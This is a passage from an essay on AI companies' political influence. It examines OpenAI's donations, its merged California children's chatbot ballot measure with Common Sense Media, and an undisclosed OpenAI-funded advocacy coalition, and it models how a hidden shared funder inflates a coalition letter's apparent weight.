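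OpenAI could answer that Brockman's political donations are personal. The donations also don't necessarily contradict the company's request for federal rules, because a company that wants a single mild federal law has reason both to ask for rules and to help candidates who would block strict ones. But then its request is not much of a concession. For the request to count as a statement against interest, the company would have to name the burdensome provisions it accepts, and its leaders would have to stop funding the people who would remove them.

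#### Paying third parties

Companies also fund outside groups whose opinions carry more weight than their own. In November 2026, OpenAI publicly announced $2 million for an international network of researchers who study AI and children, in *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. The network's findings will need the usual scrutiny for dependence on a funder, but readers can know to apply it because the funding is public.

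In a California case, by contrast, two opponents became allies. In 2025 OpenAI and other technology companies lobbied against a bill on children's use of chatbots, which the advocacy group Common Sense Media co-sponsored and Governor Newsom vetoed, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then prepared rival ballot measures, which they merged on 9 January 2026 into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the measure's author and said that it would require companies to estimate users' ages, give parents controls and stop advertising aimed at children.

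Other child-safety groups were not persuaded. In March EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. The coalition objected that the measure protected children too narrowly, limited families' ability to sue and let companies write their own rules. At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric crises that they linked to ChatGPT.

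By then the sponsors had put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition began asking advocacy groups to endorse a list of priorities, which the San Francisco Standard called "vague but fairly uncontroversial", according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. According to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*, the Standard also reported that OpenAI entirely funded the coalition and that the messages asking for support did not mention the company. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that at least two organisations withdrew when they found out. One organiser called it "a very grimy feeling". Golin had declined to join after discovering OpenAI's role, about two months before the company endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act,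 which may help explain the cool reply.

OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a California form that the company signed on 22 January, lists a committee whose registered title includes "sponsored by OpenAI". Anyone who searched the state's filings could have found this, so "secretly" in the headline is a little strong. But organisers at small nonprofits do not usually search campaign filings before answering an email about children's safety.

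### The broad coalition with one hidden funder

Critics of such coalitions argue that a broad one with a hidden funder is worse than a narrow one that is open about its money. The formula for witnesses who share a funder shows why. Suppose a legislator receives a letter from 12 child-safety groups and assumes they reached their views almost separately, with a correlation of 0.1 between their errors. The letter then seems to be worth about 5.7 independent voices. If one company wrote the text and recruited the signatories, the correlation might be 0.9, and the letter would be worth about 1.1. A letter from three safety groups that openly share a donor, with a correlation of 0.5, would be worth 1.5. The legislator would give the first letter about five times the weight it deserves and the second roughly the right weight, because its shared donor is disclosed.

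| Coalition | Independent voices it seems to offer | Independent voices it offers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 groups, one hidden funder | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| 3 groups, one declared donor | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The correlation of 0.9 may be too high. Each of the 12 groups read the list of priorities and could have refused to sign, so their signatures show that people who care about children's safety find those priorities acceptable. But the groups might not accept the funder's omissions. A child-safety group might gladly endorse parental controls without noticing that the list left out lawsuits, and legislators could take its name as support for a bill that shields companies from lawsuits.

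Hidden funding also harms groups that had no part in it. After the story broke, a legislator who received a letter from another parents' alliance had reason to wonder who was behind it, even if the members had paid for it themselves. Staff can settle much of that doubt by asking the organiser who paid for the outreach, who wrote the first draft and which proposals the signatories wanted but did not get.
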